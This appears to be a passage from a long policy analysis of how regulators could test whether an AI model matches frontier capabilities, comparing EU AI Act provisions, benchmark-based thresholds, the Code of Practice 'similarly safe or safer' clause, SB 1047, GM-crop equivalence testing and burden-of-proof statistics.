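A difference of three questions could easily be due to chance. For a model that gets a little over 40% right, the standard error on 198 questions is about 3.5 percentage points, or seven questions. Treating the two models' answers as independent gives a standard error of about 5 points for the difference, which the formula converts to 0.16. A 95% interval for the gap that counts only the uncertainty in GPQA would therefore run from roughly −0.37 to +0.27. The real interval would probably be narrower, because both models answered the same questions and the researchers recommend averaging three runs, but even an interval half as wide would include zero.

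So the data don't show that Mistral Large is weaker than GPT-4o, yet of the two, only GPT-4o has high-impact capabilities under the proposal. In drug-testing terms, the proposal has a reference but no equivalence margin, and it treats each observed score as exact. A margin of 0.1 applied to the observed scores would include Mistral Large. A margin of 0.2 would also include GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model. Hobbhahn and colleagues don't discuss which margin a regulator should want.

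A single score can also hide differences between models. Mistral Large is 8 points better than GPT-4o at mathematics and somewhat worse at everything else, and these differences nearly cancel out in the formula. The rules for generic drugs don't allow differences to offset each other in this way. The first component accounts for 69% of the variation among the 33 models. The threshold ignores the remaining 31%, which is mostly differences in what models are good at.

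### Cheap tests first

The researchers suggest testing in steps to avoid running every benchmark on a model that is obviously far behind. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is excluded. The rest are tested on GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45% respectively. Only the models that remain go on to the other, more expensive tests and receive an overall score. The researchers call these percentages illustrative.

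The middle step doesn't make clear whether a model drops out after missing one of the two cut-offs or only after missing both. If one miss is enough, 14 of the 33 models in the example pass the first step and 11 pass the second, including all nine at or above the threshold. The screen therefore seems to work on this data, but it adds three more cut-offs without margins. Mistral Large clears the GPQA cut-off by fewer than four questions.

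The full proposal would add SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing faults in real software, and MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. In both, a model acts as an agent and uses tools to do longer practical work. To limit cost, the proposal would use only 50 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. Each task would then be worth 2 percentage points, and the score of a model that solved half of them would have a standard error of about 7 points. This larger sampling error makes the lack of an equivalence margin more serious.

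They also offer a simpler version, in which the regulator rescales each benchmark from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average, with weights taken from the data or set by experts. With equal weights, GPT-4o averages 63.8% and Mistral Large 63.5%. Anyone can check that calculation, and it ranks these two models in the same order as the more complicated version, so there is little reason to prefer that version for a legal test.

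### What the robustness checks measured

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested whether changing the data would change the ranking. They added random noise to the scores, left out benchmarks and left out models. Each time they compared the new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The rankings held up well. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points gave a tau of 0.966, and leaving out any one benchmark gave between 0.913 and 0.932. With only two benchmarks, tau was between 0.80 and 0.88. When the researchers worked out the formula from just three randomly chosen models, tau averaged 0.81. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes.

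That conclusion is fair for the ranking as a whole, but a legal threshold depends on the order of a few models near the border. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so if GPT-4o and Mistral Large swapped places and nothing else changed, tau would be a nearly perfect 0.996, but Mistral Large's legal status would change. Counting how often each model crosses the threshold would be a more useful check. The smallest amount of noise they tried, 2.5 points, is also less than the chance error in a single run of GPQA Diamond.

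The researchers acknowledge most of the weaknesses. They call the example a proof of concept with many known failures and say they chose GPT-4o arbitrarily. They also leave open whether their method is a suitable legal tool. By July 2025, five months after the example, they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic border model.

Some of the results are plainly faulty. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st of 33 because it kept reaching its output limit before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, is listed at 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. The researchers statistically estimated a few missing entries, and this may be one of them. Such errors affect other models too, because the researchers also used the faulty entries to calculate the weights.

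The benchmarks are now out of date. In the example, o3-mini scored 95% on MATH level 5 and 97% on HumanEval, which left little room to tell better models apart, and the researchers thought HumanEval might be saturated by May 2025. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, rates it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). The researchers expected benchmarks to go out of date and recommended a review every six months, so the method could still be used with newer tests.

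### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Pacchiardi and colleagues deal with a different legal problem, which is deciding when a developer's constant modifications have turned a model into a new one with its own obligations. They think there is no objective answer, since software can change by any amount. They propose measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed and describe two ways to do so.

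The first uses capability profiles. Evaluators estimate the model's level in four broad cognitive domains from how difficult a task it can handle in each, both before and after the modification. They then add up the four changes, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

distance = |change 1| + |change 2| + |change 3| + |change 4|.

A modification that raises one level by 0.5 and lowers another by 0.5 has a distance of 1.0, the same as one that raises a single level by 1.0. The researchers considered using only the largest of the four changes, which would give 0.5 in the first case and 1.0 in the second. They preferred the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up. For example, two updates that each raise the same ability by 0.4 produce a distance of 0.8 from the original.

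This helps only if someone compares the updates with the original model. With a threshold of 0.5, a regulator who compared each update only with the one before would never count any of them as a new model. Small differences can build up in a similar way along a chain of 510(k) predicates.

The second way looks at individual answers. The researchers suggest a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probability agreement), which other researchers developed to compare language models on multiple-choice questions:

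CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models choose the same option. Expected agreement is the same probability for two unrelated models that are equally accurate. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for models that agree no more often than expected by chance.

Two unrelated models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so their expected agreement is about 65%. If two models with this accuracy agree on 90% of questions, their CAPA is about 0.71. If they agree on only 65%, it is about 0, even though their accuracy is identical.

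The two measures can therefore give opposite results. Two models with the same capability profile may get different questions wrong. A modified model may also answer every easy question as before but improve sharply on harder ones, so most of its answers stay the same while its capability level rises.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because, they argue, general-purpose models are defined by their ability to do many kinds of task. Evaluators would need an impractically large set of benchmarks to capture a broad change from individual answers. CAPA also works best with the probabilities a model assigns to each option, which an outsider may not have. CAPA is better suited to narrow questions, such as whether a modification has changed how a model answers questions in one sensitive field.

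Neither measure would work for the AI Act's question about the frontier without changes. "Match or exceed" depends on direction, but both measures ignore it, so a model that has become much worse counts as just as different as one that has become much better. Profiles would be easy to adapt by keeping the plus and minus signs, but CAPA measures resemblance and doesn't show which model is ahead.

The researchers acknowledge that the profile method can also miss modifications that leave a model's abilities unchanged but alter its propensities, meaning what it tends to do with those abilities. For example, a model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests might have the same profile as before. They suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave the details for later work.

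They do not set a threshold for either measure. Some threshold is necessary because a model whose output is partly random will differ slightly even from itself, but they think policymakers should choose it. They add that the choice should draw on data about how many modified models each possible threshold would catch, which they did not have.

Testing every modified model would be a burden, so they looked for shortcuts, such as the amount of computation or data used in the modification. These would play the same role as the 10^25 threshold in the AI Act. But a developer can usually remove a skill far more easily than add one, and some training methods change a model more than others for the same computation. The researchers concluded that regulators would have to run experiments on the common methods before relying on any of these shortcuts. They proposed a protocol for the experiments but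 reported no results from it.

### "Similarly safe or safer"

The clause in the *Code of Practice* is the only one of the four drafts now in use. It belongs to the chapter on safety and security, which companies can sign to show how they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. A statement on the chapter in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of such models. The clause relieves a company of some duties if its new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The company compares the two models separately for each systemic risk, such as the risk that a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, so a new model can qualify for one risk but not another.

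A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions.

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
2. The company has enough information about it. The Code takes this for granted for the company's own models. For another developer's model, the company has the same assurance only if it has everything it would need to assess the model's risks itself, including the parameters.
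3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The first condition allows the use of older models that may never have had a full assessment, just as devices from before May 1976 can be 510(k) predicates. The third partly offsets this by barring a company from relying on an old model it has reason to think is dangerous. In practice, the second will limit most companies to their own earlier models, since rivals rarely share that much.

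The new model must also meet three conditions. After identifying the risks, the company must not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must all be "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. Finally, the company must not know of any difference between the models, such as in architecture, tools or safeguards, that could reasonably be expected to materially increase the risk.

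This structure is closer to the FDA's flowchart for devices than to a bioequivalence test. Two of the conditions require judgement about what has changed, and a good benchmark score can't compensate for failing them. This is a strength because a new model might have the same scores as the old one and still be riskier because it can now run unsupervised for days.

The benchmark condition is the reverse of "match or exceed", because the company wants to show that its model is no more capable than the reference. The word "all" makes the condition hard to satisfy literally. Suppose the two models are equally capable, the company runs five unrelated benchmarks, and chance alone decides which model scores higher on each. The new model then has only about a 3% chance of scoring no higher than the reference on every one.

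The allowance for error is supposed to prevent this, but a negligible allowance may be too small. If both models get 60% right on a 500-question benchmark, chance alone can produce a difference of 6 points in either direction. The company would need more than 18,000 questions to bring that down to 1 point, though fewer if the two models tended to get the same questions right, as an update and its predecessor probably would. Yet the Code allows the company to use "light-weight" benchmarks.

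Two other provisions complicate the margin. A company may disregard a minor increase in capability if it causes no material increase in risk, which makes the test looser. It must also allow for measurement error and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which makes the test stricter. Suppose a new model scores 2 points higher on a test of hacking skills. With some support in the text, one company could call this a negligible error and claim the exemption, while another could reason that the true difference might be 8 points and conclude that it doesn't qualify. The glossary mentions sample size, statistical significance and power as ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but the Code sets no minimum for any of them.

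A company whose model qualifies is spared several duties:

- it need not have independent outside experts evaluate the model for the risk in question;
- after release, it need not give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards;
- it need not update its report to the AI Office every six months, provided the model qualifies for every risk identified;
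- it need not publish a summary of that report.

The company must still assess and reduce the risks, and it must justify its use of the clause in the report, so the AI Office can examine the comparison. But the requirements the clause lifts are mostly for scrutiny by outsiders, and the company itself makes the comparison used to lift them. This is reasonable for a slightly smaller version of a model that outsiders have already tested, but harder to defend when the reference is an old model that no outsider ever examined.

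The Code doesn't clearly rule out chains. A model that qualifies under the clause has still been through a risk assessment, so it could perhaps become the reference for the next model. The Code is stricter than the FDA's rules when a reference model loses its safe status. The company then has six months to find another reference or take on the full duties for the newer model, whereas a recalled device can remain a valid predicate.

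A separate provision in the same chapter makes a much cruder comparison. A company need not protect a model against theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little. However, the Code has no margin or method for deciding what is inferior, and a model could be weaker than a downloadable one overall but better at finding security flaws.

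The Commission has begun to publish studies of how companies should read the Code. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk and includes a detailed checklist. There appears to be no similar study of the "similarly safe or safer" clause, although its wording needs at least as much explanation.

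### The performance clause that California dropped

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to make developers of the most powerful models take precautions against catastrophic harm. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. An early version also covered models trained with enough computation to be expected to have "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, as measured by commonly used benchmarks.

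The purpose was to stop developers from escaping the law by training more efficiently. But the bill did not define "similar" or name the benchmarks, and it fixed the reference at the 2024 level. Because training methods improve every year, cheaper and cheaper models would have reached that level, and the law would eventually have covered small companies whose models were far behind the frontier. The EU's definition avoids this particular problem because its reference rises with the most advanced models.

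The early bill also let developers claim an exemption for a covered model by comparing it with another model. The covered model had to perform worse on all the relevant benchmarks, and have no greater general capability, than a model that either clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or was already exempt. Because an exempt model could serve as the comparison, the rule would have allowed chains of exemptions, each based on the previous one.

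Startups and developers of freely downloadable models complained that they could not tell whether the bill would apply to them. By the summer of 2024, legislators had removed the performance clause and limited the bill to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers can calculate both figures in advance, but nobody could have said how similar a model's performance had to be for the old clause to apply.

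Deleting the clause made the bill clearer but gave its opponents a different argument. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The clause would have covered some of those smaller models.

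## The case against making sameness the test

Governor Newsom objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that a model's size does not show how dangerous it is. Critics of sameness tests argue that a model's similarity to other models does not show this either. Food regulators had a similar argument in the 1990s about genetically modified (GM) crops, and came away with a clearer idea of what a comparison is for.

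### Substantial equivalence in food

In 1990 a committee of two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, recommended that regulators assess a GM food mainly by comparing its chemical composition with that of its natural ancestor. Regulators would require further tests only if the comparison found large and important differences, according to edie's *GM update food safety tests misguided say scientists*, an environmental news report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, named this approach substantial equivalence in its *Safety Evaluation of Foods Derived by Modern Biotechnology* in 1993. The term came from the FDA's rules for medical devices.

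The reasoning is sensible up to a point. An ordinary potato contains natural toxins, and nobody has ever had to prove it safe the way a drug company proves a drug safe. Kleter, van der Voet and colleagues (2023) explain in *Comparative safety assessment of genetically modified crops* that foods from crops are complex mixtures. Assessors of a new potato therefore look for hazards that are new or different from those in the old one, rather than trying to find every hazard.

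Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer attacked substantial equivalence in *Nature* on 7 October 1999. They argued mainly that scientists could not reliably predict a food's toxic effects from its chemical composition. They pointed out that winemakers have known the chemistry and flavour of grapes for centuries, yet nobody understands how a grape's genes produce its flavour. If composition is a poor guide to toxicity, two foods can match on every measured nutrient and one can still be harmful. In a passage quoted on the website of IATP, a US farm policy institute, they called substantial equivalence "a commercial and political judgment masquerading as if it were a scientific one". They wanted much stricter testing.

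The replies came within days. Reuters (1999) reported that scientists were angry and thought the commentary flawed. In *Need for Testing of Bioengineered Foods Debated*, a US government news report, Porter wrote that defenders of the existing rules called the criticism short-sighted and ill-informed. Miller (1999), a former FDA official, gave a more substantial answer, arguing that the critics had misunderstood the term "substantial equivalence", which the OECD never meant as a scientific principle, and had overlooked the standards that already applied to new foods.

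Miller's reply gives away a good deal. If substantial equivalence is not a scientific test of safety, then something else has to be, and regulators have to say what. International bodies largely accepted this. The FAO and the WHO convened experts to review the basis and limits of the concept. In 2003 the Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards body, adopted guidelines under which, as Kleter and colleagues summarise them, the comparison is a starting point and not itself a safety assessment. (The Institute of Medicine reached a similar view of the 510(k) pathway in 2011.)

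### Two tests for every crop

The European Food Safety Authority then set out a detailed statistical method for this comparison in its *Scientific Opinion on Statistical considerations for the safety evaluation of GMOs* (2010). Four of the experts involved, van der Voet, Perry and colleagues, explained and tested it in *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences between genetically modified and reference plant varieties* (2011). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 503/2013* made the method binding.

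The company grows its GM crop at eight or more sites, next to two kinds of comparator. The first is the conventional counterpart, a plant with nearly the same genes but without the modification. The second is ordinary commercial varieties with a history of safe use, at least six over the whole trial. If the modification makes the crop tolerate a weedkiller, the company has to grow it both with and without that weedkiller, because spraying might itself change the plant.

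Statisticians then run two tests on each characteristic, such as the amount of a vitamin.

- **Difference:** is the GM crop different from its counterpart? The null hypothesis is that it isn't. This test looks for changes that the modification may have caused.
- **Equivalence:** does the GM crop fall within the range of the commercial varieties? The null hypothesis is that it differs from them by at least a set limit. This test asks whether the crop is outside what people already eat.

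There is no agreed range for vitamins in maize like the 80–125% used for generic drugs, so researchers calculate the limits from the trial itself. Van der Voet and colleagues estimate the range that would contain the middle 95% of commercial varieties, then widen it to allow for uncertainty in the estimate. A nutrient that varies a lot between commercial varieties therefore gets wide limits. They describe these as limits on natural variation and "not true safety limits".

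A drug company's bioequivalence study either passes or fails. The regulation for crops has four categories, based on where the GM crop's average and its 90% interval lie. The last column gives the results of a real maize trial that van der Voet and colleagues analysed.

| Category | Average | 90% interval | Conclusion | Characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | Inside the limits | Wholly inside | Equivalent | 44 |
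| ii | Inside | Crosses a limit | Equivalence more likely than not | 5 |
| iii | Outside | Crosses a limit | Non-equivalence more likely than not | 2 |
| iv | Outside | Wholly outside | Not equivalent | 0 |

(The trial covered 53 characteristics. For the other two, the commercial varieties showed no measurable variation of their own, so the method gave no usable limits.)

Each of the first three categories can occur with or without a significant difference from the counterpart, which makes six outcomes. The fourth category adds only a seventh, because it normally comes with a significant difference. If the counterpart lies inside the limits, an interval wholly outside them can't include zero.

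Glycine and niacin in the maize trial show why the two tests are worth having together. The GM maize had 3.5% more glycine, an amino acid, than its counterpart. The difference was significant, but the level of 3.17 was within the limits of about 3.0 to 3.8, so the maize was both different and equivalent in glycine. Niacin, a B vitamin, was more troubling. Its level was 18.2 in the counterpart but 15.9 in the GM maize, below the lower limit of 16.1. The interval for the GM maize ran from roughly 15.3 to 16.5 and so extended above the limit, which put niacin in category iii.

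Palmitic acid, a fatty acid, was also in category iii, at 38% above the commercial average. But the level in the unmodified counterpart was nearly as high, and the two did not differ significantly, so the modification probably contributed little. A regulator who ran only the equivalence test would have learned that the level was unusual, but not that it was also unusual in the unmodified plant.

### Objections to the crop method

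Scientists from the seed industry didn't object to taking natural variation into account, but they thought this method was badly flawed. Ward, Nemeth and colleagues (2012), in *Comments on the paper "A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences…"*, pointed out that the equivalence limits depend on which commercial varieties a company plants, so two similar GM crops could get opposite results because one company chose a more varied set. They wanted everyone to use the same limits.

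They also showed by simulation that the difference test raises too many false alarms if varieties respond differently to different sites. The false alarm rate was meant to be 10% but rose to between 29% and 36%. Van der Voet and colleagues replied that they agreed such effects matter and that their method could account for them, but they saw no reason to delay the method until everyone agreed on how to do this.

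Since then the difference test has flagged many differences that look harmless. For maize 4114, a GM variety that EFSA assessed in 2018, Kleter and colleagues report that 68 of 142 comparisons with the counterpart were significant. Chance alone would produce about seven at the 5% level (more if the industry scientists are right about false alarms), so many of these differences were probably real. Yet none fell into category iii or iv. Kleter and colleagues therefore propose dropping the difference test and the counterpart, and keeping only the comparison with commercial varieties. This would save money, but the regulator would lose results like the one for palmitic acid.

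The results don't determine whether a crop is safe. Under the regulation, the risk assessment starts with the comparison and a study of the inserted DNA, and the company must then consider toxicity, allergies and nutrition. Van der Voet and colleagues warn against ever using the statistics to make automatic decisions about safety. If a crop has no suitable counterpart, the regulation requires a full assessment of the food itself instead of a comparative one. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule for a model with an ability that no earlier model has.

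The objection that likeness does not show safety is therefore correct, but it counts against some AI rules more than others. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model that matches the frontier takes on duties to evaluate and reduce its risks. Nobody treats the match as evidence that the model is safe, so the comparison serves roughly the same purpose as it does for crops. The objection applies more strongly to the "similarly safe or safer" clause in the Code of Practice, because a company can use its model's likeness to an older one to skip outside evaluation.

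### A number that developers can calculate

Other critics would rather not compare models at all, because comparison takes time and money and the answer is often uncertain. Two honest laboratories could easily disagree about whether a candidate matches the frontier, but they should rarely disagree about whether a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations exceeds a threshold of 10^25.

Bullock and colleagues (2024) set out the legal case for compute thresholds in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Regulators can measure and verify training compute fairly easily, and developers can estimate it before training begins, so they know early whether the rules will apply. Capabilities are much harder to measure, and generally nobody can measure them until the model exists. A rule that depends on capabilities is therefore awkward to apply to training.

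The weakness of a compute threshold is that it uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and either proxy can fail. Suppose that better methods let developers reach the same capability with a third of the compute each year. A model that needs 10^25 operations today would need only about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years, far below the EU's threshold, with exactly the same abilities. Meanwhile, as the leading models improve, models that are no longer close to the frontier continue to cross the threshold.

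A similar problem arose in the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined as machines above a threshold of theoretical operations per second. As Bullock and colleagues recount, ordinary commercial computers soon reached that threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls did little or nothing.

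Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that compute thresholds, too, are already becoming a less reliable measure of AI capability. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved on earlier models partly by spending more computation on each answer, which a training-compute threshold does not count. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less than SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations.

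Counting compute has also become harder. Regulators have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, and whether any of one AI model's compute counts towards the next if the first model discovered a more efficient design for it. They can answer such questions (the EU already counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data), but each answer gives developers another way to stay just under the threshold.

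These examples show that compute can be a very inaccurate measure of particular models, especially those near the threshold, but they don't show that it is useless. Bullock and colleagues note that of the technical inputs a regulator could use, compute is often considered the most closely correlated with performance, and it is difficult to manipulate. It seems reasonable for deciding which models to examine first, but a poor basis for a final decision about any one of them.

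### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the rules to depend on the company. In their example, the rules would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They don't insist on that figure. Companies change more slowly than models do, and legislators understand budgets better than training methods.

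Such a rule also avoids the question of when a modified model becomes a new one, which Pacchiardi and colleagues needed a measurement framework to address. The developer would report at regular intervals on whatever it was building, however it divided its work into models. The rules could also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as an employee who sabotages the safety systems or a rival government that steals a training secret.

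The obvious way to evade a rule based on spending would be to split the spending between several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. They add that evasion would be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier.

Their proposal deals less well with a developer that really is small. A company that reached the frontier on $300 million a year would fall outside it, however capable its model. They acknowledge that dangerous capabilities might one day spread to many developers well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for that situation. Spending is also a less direct measure of capability than compute. The proposal works best for deciding which companies a government should watch closely, and it would not identify every model that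 deserves attention.

### Dangerous at any rank

The spread of dangerous capabilities is also a problem for parity tests. Suppose experts agree that a model becomes hazardous once it can complete 60% of a set of tasks in planning biological experiments. In the first year, the best models complete 40%. A parity test imposes the heaviest duties on them, although none of them is hazardous in this respect. Three years later, the best models complete 90% and a cheaper one completes 65%. The cheaper model doesn't match the frontier, so the parity test doesn't impose those duties on it, although it has passed the 60% threshold.

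The alternative is to attach duties to the dangerous capability itself. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and his successor revoked, took this approach in its main definition, which covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. Some developers set similar thresholds for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" levels in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. These levels are defined by the harm a model could make possible, so a model can reach one even if all its rivals already have.

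This objection is the most serious because it concerns what the duties are supposed to prevent. But absolute thresholds have practical problems of their own. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that nobody yet agrees on which properties are dangerous enough or how to measure them. They also point out that if a developer takes on duties only when it finds a dangerous capability, it has a good reason not to look for one.

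A relative test can be defended on the grounds that a model's rank can indicate how well people understand it. Bullock and colleagues describe an "epistemic" approach, in which the law singles out the models whose abilities are least familiar. They compare this to US chemicals law, which places extra controls on substances that aren't on the government's list of known ones. A frontier model may be able to do things that nobody has seen a model do before, which is a reason to examine it even if it turns out to be harmless. Once regulators know what models of that generation can do, they can turn to newer ones. This defence justifies examining the frontier, but it doesn't justify neglecting the models behind it, because familiar things can still be dangerous, as chlorine is.

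A law could also use both kinds of test. A parity test or a compute threshold could decide which developers have to run dangerous-capability tests, and absolute thresholds could then decide which safeguards their models need. Developers at the frontier could no longer avoid duties by not testing for dangerous capabilities. The cheaper model in the example would still be exempt unless the law added a separate rule for models behind the frontier.

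### What the AI Act already settles

For the EU there is also a legal reply to all of these proposals. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and compute only raises a presumption. Bullock and colleagues describe the EU's compute threshold as sufficient but not necessary, whereas in the executive order's interim definition it was both. (Even "sufficient" is slightly too strong, since a provider can contest the presumption.)

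The Commission can update the threshold under Article 51(3) but not the definition in Article 3(64), and under the EU treaties a delegated act can change only the non-essential parts of a law. To replace the comparison entirely with compute, spending or a list of dangerous capabilities, the Commission would have to ask the European Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

That reply is right that someone must compare the candidate with the frontier when the presumption is in dispute or doesn't apply. But the comparison doesn't have to be a statistical equivalence test. It could instead rest on expert judgement of the kind the FDA uses for devices. If few providers contest the presumption and the Commission designates few models below the compute threshold, compute will determine the outcome in nearly every case even without a change in the law.

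The legal reply also offers no way to put a hazardous but weaker model under the heaviest duties. A model with a dangerous skill in one field but middling capabilities overall would be hard to fit into a definition that refers to the most advanced models, and it might have too few users for the Commission to designate it for its impact. And the reply describes only current law, which EU legislators could change.

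## Who must prove what, and who gains from a poor test

A company that sells a generic drug wants regulators to find its product the same as the original, and so does a device maker that files a 510(k). Under the AI Act, a match brings extra duties, so a provider near the border will usually want the Commission to find its model different. (There will be exceptions, since some providers may like appearing on the Commission's public list of the most capable models.)

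A provider could easily tell customers that its model rivals the leaders while telling the Commission that it doesn't. Both statements could be honest, because advertisers choose flattering benchmarks. FDA reviewers work out a device's intended use from its proposed labelling, and the Commission could likewise read a provider's advertisements alongside its notification.

The drug rules work partly because the company wants a match. If it recruits too few volunteers, the confidence interval is too wide and the application fails, so the company has a reason to run a large enough study. If an AI regulator copied the test unchanged, with "not a match" as the null hypothesis and the provider running the study, a provider that wanted its model classed as different from the frontier could get that result by running a poor test.

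### Three ways to assign the burden

Only the lower limit matters, because a stronger model also qualifies under "match or exceed". The candidate matches or exceeds the reference if d is above −δ, and falls short otherwise. A law can assign the burden of proof in at least three ways.

- **The regulator proves a match.** The null hypothesis is that the candidate falls short (d ≤ −δ). The regulator succeeds if the whole interval lies above −δ, which is the ordinary non-inferiority test.
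- **The provider proves a shortfall.** The null hypothesis is that the candidate matches or exceeds the reference (d ≥ −δ). The provider succeeds if the whole interval lies below −δ.
- **Someone runs a plain test of difference.** The null hypothesis is that the two models are equal (d = 0). The candidate counts as a match unless the whole interval lies below zero.

A regulator and a provider who use the same data and margin can't both succeed, but they can both fail.

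### The same gap with 500 and 2,000 questions

Suppose that a candidate and a reference answer the same questions, and that on 20% of them one model is right and the other wrong. The observed difference is −3 percentage points. Out of every 1,000 questions, then, the reference alone answers 115 correctly and the candidate alone answers 85. With n questions, the standard error of the difference is

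√((0.20 − 0.03²) / n).

For 500 questions, the standard error is about 2.0 points. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, so it runs from −6.3 to +0.3. For 2,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.0 point and the interval runs from −4.6 to −1.4. The table applies the three rules with a margin of 5 points, again an arbitrary choice.

| Rule | 500 questions | 2,000 questions |
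|---|---|---|
| Regulator proves a match | Not proved, no extra duties | Proved, extra duties |
| Provider proves a shortfall | Not proved, extra duties | Not proved, extra duties |
| Plain test of difference | No significant difference, extra duties | Significant difference, no extra duties |

With 500 questions, neither side can prove its case, because the interval includes both −5 and zero. The model's legal status therefore depends entirely on who has the burden of proof.

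With 2,000 questions, the regulator can prove a match, while a provider that bears the burden of proof still can't prove a shortfall. The difference between the models is also statistically significant, so under the plain test of difference the extra duties don't apply to the candidate, even though its shortfall is smaller than the margin. With enough questions, a provider could use that test to avoid the duties for almost any gap, however small. If the true gap were 1 point, about 12,400 questions would give the provider an 80% chance of avoiding them.

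For clinical trials, the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses 95% intervals rather than 90% for both kinds of comparison, so the chance of wrongly accepting a product at the edge of the margin is 2.5%. By that standard, the interval for 2,000 questions would be −4.96 to −1.04, and the model would still qualify as a match by a few hundredths of a point.

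A regulator planning a test also has to allow for luck. If the true gap is 3 points, the regulator needs about 3,100 questions for an 80% chance of proving a match. If the models are really equal, it needs about 500. The provider needs about 470 questions for the same chance of proving that its model falls short by more than the margin if the model is really 10 points behind, and about 1,300 if it is 8 points behind. Both figures assume that the two models still disagree on 20% of questions.

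More questions reduce the range of results in which the burden decides the outcome, but don't eliminate it.

| Questions | Match proved if the observed difference is above | Shortfall proved if it is below |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −1.7 | −8.2 |
| 2,000 | −3.4 | −6.6 |
| 10,000 | −4.3 | −5.7 |

Few benchmarks have thousands of questions. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198. The burden of proof could therefore matter as much as the margin for models near the border.

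### What EU law says and what it leaves to inference

The provider of a model above the compute threshold has to make the first argument. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission says that the provider should bear "the burden of adducing evidence" against the presumption.

Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The phrase in the guidelines sounds more like a burden of producing evidence. Article 52(3) of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, suggests a burden of persuasion, because a provider that was "not able to demonstrate" its case loses.

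Even so, the provider may not have to prove a shortfall in the statistical sense. The guidelines require arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, and a claim can be called into question without being disproved. A provider with the 500-question result could argue that an interval reaching down to −6.3 raises an obvious doubt. The Commission could answer that the doubt isn't manifest, because the same interval is compatible with two equal models. The Commission's argument is stronger, but this conclusion is an inference, since neither text mentions confidence intervals.

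Below the compute threshold, the Commission usually has to act first. Under the guidelines, high benchmark scores alone do not oblige a provider to notify the Commission, except for certain modified versions of models that already have high-impact capabilities. The scientific panel can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, as the European Commission's *Article 90* explains, but an alert only starts the process.

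Under Article 52(4), the Commission then "may designate" the model on the basis of the criteria in Annex XIII. The article doesn't specify who must prove what. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions, so it is reasonable to infer that the Commission must show that the model is equivalent, a burden similar to the regulator's in the table. But the Commission may be able to avoid a close dispute over capability by relying on the model's reach or number of users. After designation, the burden shifts to the provider, which must give new reasons to have the decision reassessed.

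If these inferences are right, two providers could submit the same 500-question result, and only the one whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train would keep the extra duties, at least on grounds of capability. Training compute is itself evidence of capability, so it makes sense to ask for more proof from a provider whose model used a lot of it. This reasoning weakens as more models of ordinary capability pass the threshold, which the Commission partly allows for by considering how far a model exceeds it.

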